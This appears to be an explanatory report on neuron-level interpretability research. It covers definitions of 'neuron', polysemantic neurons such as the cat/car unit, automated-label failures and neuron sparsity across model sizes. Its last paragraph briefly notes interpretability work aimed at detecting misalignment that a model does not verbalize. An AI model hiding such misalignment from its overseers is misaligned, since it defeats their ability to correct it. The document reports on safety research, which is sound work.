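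Part of the disagreement with Marks and colleagues is about the word "neuron", so both sides could be right about the units they examined. Cammarata and Arora and colleagues mean the units inside a layer's feed-forward part. Marks and colleagues mean any single number in the activations they studied, including those that layers pass to each other. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trial results, used the word in a similar way and found that 46% of autoencoder features passed a standard test of interpretability, compared with 25% of its "neurons" and 20% of random directions.

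A famous neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Someone who had labelled it a cat neuron and deleted it as irrelevant to traffic would have removed something the network used to recognize cars.

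Automated labels can mislead too. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that an automated tool labeled with unrelated functions. The neuron often detected that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. Such descriptions cover what activates a neuron, but someone editing the model also needs to know what the neuron adds to the output.

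Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for editors, but they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an editor who understands every neuron involved in a fact might still have to change many of them.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a written description of a neuron could predict its behaviour. Given the description, another model distinguished passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy comparison, and someone editing a model who is worried about rare, harmful behaviour needs descriptions that hold in unusual situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026)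 similarly objects that how readable neurons seem depends on the texts researchers test them on. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

They also found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Most of those neurons may have nothing to do with the concept an editor wants to remove, but the editor would have to check many more of them in a large model to be sure that no other route remains.

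Other researchers doubt that the new findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.
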